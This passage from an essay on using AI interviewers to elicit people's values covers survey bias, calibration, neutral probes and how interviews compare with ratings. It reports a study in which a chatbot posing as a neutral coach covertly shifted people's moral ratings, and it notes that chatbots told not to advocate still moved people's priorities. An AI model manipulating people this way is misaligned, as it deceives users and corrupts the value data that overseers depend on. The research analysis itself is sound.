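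Groups can also seem to disagree because they understand a question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of some raters taking "helpful" to mean informative, while others take it to mean emotionally supportive or practical. Each rater may be consistent, so asking them the same question twice wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy, called calibration, is to assign a random part of the sample to human interviewers or a form and use the difference to correct the AI's results. If the AI interviews show 47% and the form shows 52%, the estimated bias is −5 points, and removing it gives 52%, which is the form's own result. The corrected figure also has the form's margin of error, so adding AI interviews doesn't reduce the number of form responses needed for a precise estimate.

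The comparison group would need about 2,400 people to distinguish 52% from an even split. Interviewing them for 15 minutes each would take human interviewers 600 hours, and equally precise results for several groups would require about that many people in each. A form would be much cheaper than human interviewers. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey of Americans regularly, so it could give a random subset of respondents an AI interview with matching questions.

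The AI interviews can add precision if researchers apply the same correction to questions that the comparison group didn't answer, but this assumes that the bias is the same across questions. The bias differs in the two illustrations. Applying the correction from the question about mistakes to the one about reminders would lower the result from 47% to 42%, further from the true 52%. Also, calibration only makes AI interviews agree with another mode, which may have its own bias.

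A company could instead have one AI interview people about another. This should reduce politeness towards a particular product, but the company would have to pay for a second system and might share private answers with a competitor. It also won't remove a bias that the systems share, and in Rahman and colleagues' experiment all three companies' chatbots moved people in the same direction. In the moral graph trial, GPT-4 conducted the interviews and wrote both the cards and the stories, all to decide how ChatGPT should behave. Dividing these jobs among different models, or giving some to people, would at least keep one model's bias from entering at every stage.

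Neutral probes, such as "Can you say more about that?", are easy to write but give up some of the benefit of an adaptive interviewer. They also can't guarantee neutrality, because the AI still chooses which part of an answer to pursue. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots had instructions not to advocate anything, and people's priorities still shifted.

Checking transcripts for openly leading questions may not reveal that an interviewer is deliberately influencing people's answers. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to act as a neutral coach while moving people's ratings of an immoral act in a chosen direction. They told it to use questions and comparisons, without judging anyone or revealing its aim. A safer check is to randomly assign people to different versions of the interviewer and compare their answers.

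Letting people correct the AI's summary takes a few minutes and can fix plain misunderstandings. But many people accept wrong summaries, and those who make changes may be trying to look better rather than make the summary more accurate. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants explored a graph of values that an AI had extracted from their own chats, then imagined showing it to employers, friends or family. They often wanted an accurate version for themselves but would have shown others only parts of it. Someone editing a values card for an AI company may also be thinking about who will see it. Researchers could keep both the AI's summary and the edited version, and ask why the person made each change.

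Checking answers against behaviour would show when someone says he welcomes criticism but closes the window whenever a chatbot corrects him. However, it requires linking interviews to people's accounts, which reduces their privacy and might make them less candid.

Behaviour isn't a perfect record of values either. Edelman and colleagues point out that someone who puts career before relationships looks the same whether the reason is ambition or social pressure, and that compulsive scrolling can look like a preference for scrolling. The man may sincerely want to become better at taking criticism, and a chatbot that never corrected him would suit his habits but wouldn't help him improve. A mismatch between what he says and what he does shows that the interview can't be taken at face value, but someone still has to decide which the model should follow.

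### Why an interview may still be better than a rating

Ratings have their own biases and leave out people's reasons, so these problems with interviews don't make ratings the safer choice. In an example from Bell and colleagues, a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two possible responses both politely ask for clarification, and a rater prefers the longer one. A developer might conclude that people like detail, but the rater wrote that the shorter response seemed snarky and dismissive, partly because it asked the user to rephrase the message in English. A reward model trained on many such choices could learn to favour length when people wanted courtesy.

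People also can't easily use ratings to express a concern about something that rarely happens. Bell and colleagues compared raters' reasons for their choices with a different group's general statements about how AI should behave. The raters' reasons mostly concerned direct and helpful answers, while fairness and safety came up much more often in the general statements. If a model already refuses dangerous requests, raters will seldom see it comply with one, so training on their choices does little to keep it refusing.

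A developer may learn more from a moderately biased interview than from a precise rating on the wrong question, because follow-up questions can bring out reasons, exceptions and worries. In the Ohio State experiment, they produced more reasons than a single written "why" question did.

But much of this benefit comes from letting people use their own words, which a text field also does. All the explanations and statements that Bell and colleagues used came from forms, and people preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from ratings alone. On moral questions, the results were too uncertain to show that GATE did better than a written paragraph. There is a strong case for using an AI interviewer instead of a button, but a much weaker case for using one instead of a good text field.

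A developer could use AI interviews to find the considerations that matter to people, including ones the developer hadn't thought of. The developer could then turn these into concrete pairs of AI responses and have a separate random sample choose between them on a form, with a text field for reasons. If an interviewer had talked some people into wanting fewer reminders, that would affect which pairs the developer tested, but not how many people in the new sample chose each response.
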